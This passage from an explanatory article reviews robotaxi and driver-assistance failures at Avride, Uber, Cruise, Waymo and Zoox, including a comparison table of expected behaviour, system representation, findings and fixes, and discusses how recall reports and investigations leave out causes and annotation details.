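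Avride, which tests its cars with an operator on board, recalled software that could steer into an adjacent lane without leaving enough room for other vehicles. The company says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that "scenario-dependent constraints" could lead to inaccurate manoeuvres made with high confidence. This explanation could describe a gap in the training data, a badly set rule or something else.

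None of these companies publicly traced the behaviour to training data or annotation. The NTSB (2026) investigated crashes involving Ford's partial automation system and listed the safety issues as drunk driving, weak driver monitoring, missing requirements for recording data, and flaws in how Ford had implemented the system. It did not list training data or annotation.

| Case | What people expected | What the system represented | What investigators or the company found | What changed |
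|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Brake for a person crossing anywhere | A vehicle, bicycle or unknown object | History ignored after each change of class; no crossing goal away from crosswalks; distracted operator | History kept; crossing goal added; braking delay removed |
| Cruise, 2023 | Stay still with a person under the car | A side collision | Impact misclassified; legs detected but not tracked; wrong location | Permit suspended; software recalled |
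| Waymo, school buses | Wait until the bus's signals end | A bus that the car might be holding up | Wrong rule took priority; later, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer | Priority corrected; NHTSA is reviewing the fix |
| Waymo, roadworks | Stay out of closed lanes | Another hazard ranked higher, or no roadworks | Wrong priority, failed recognition or both | Recognition and priorities updated; lower speed near possible roadworks |
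| Zoox, smoke | Stay out of a fire scene | Smoke not reliably detected | No cause given in the recall report | Smoke detection updated |

### What the public record leaves out

A single case can prove that a gap existed and that it mattered. Uber's crash, for example, was enough to show that its software lacked a crossing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks. But these cases can't show how common such gaps are, because they became public only after someone got hurt, issued a ticket or recorded a video. Austin's school buses can carry cameras that film passing cars, but when a robotaxi crowds a cyclist, there may be no record.

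The number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered is also missing. NHTSA said in October 2025 that the cars were driving about two million miles a week, but calculating a failure rate for school buses would require that count.

The causes are often just as hard to find. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause, but it is blank in four of the five robotaxi recall reports discussed here, including *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on the flooded roads. Waymo explained the school bus fault elsewhere on its form, but companies don't have to give that much detail about their training data.

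Investigators seldom publish annotation requirements, and the public accounts of these cases do not include them. Without these requirements, nobody outside Uber can tell whether its annotators mislabelled people pushing bicycles, followed a rule that classed them as cyclists, or labelled them correctly and the network still failed to recognise one at night. Investigators could ask for the written rule and a sample of labelled images. Uber gave the NTSB detailed records of what its software detected and planned, so it could presumably have supplied these too.
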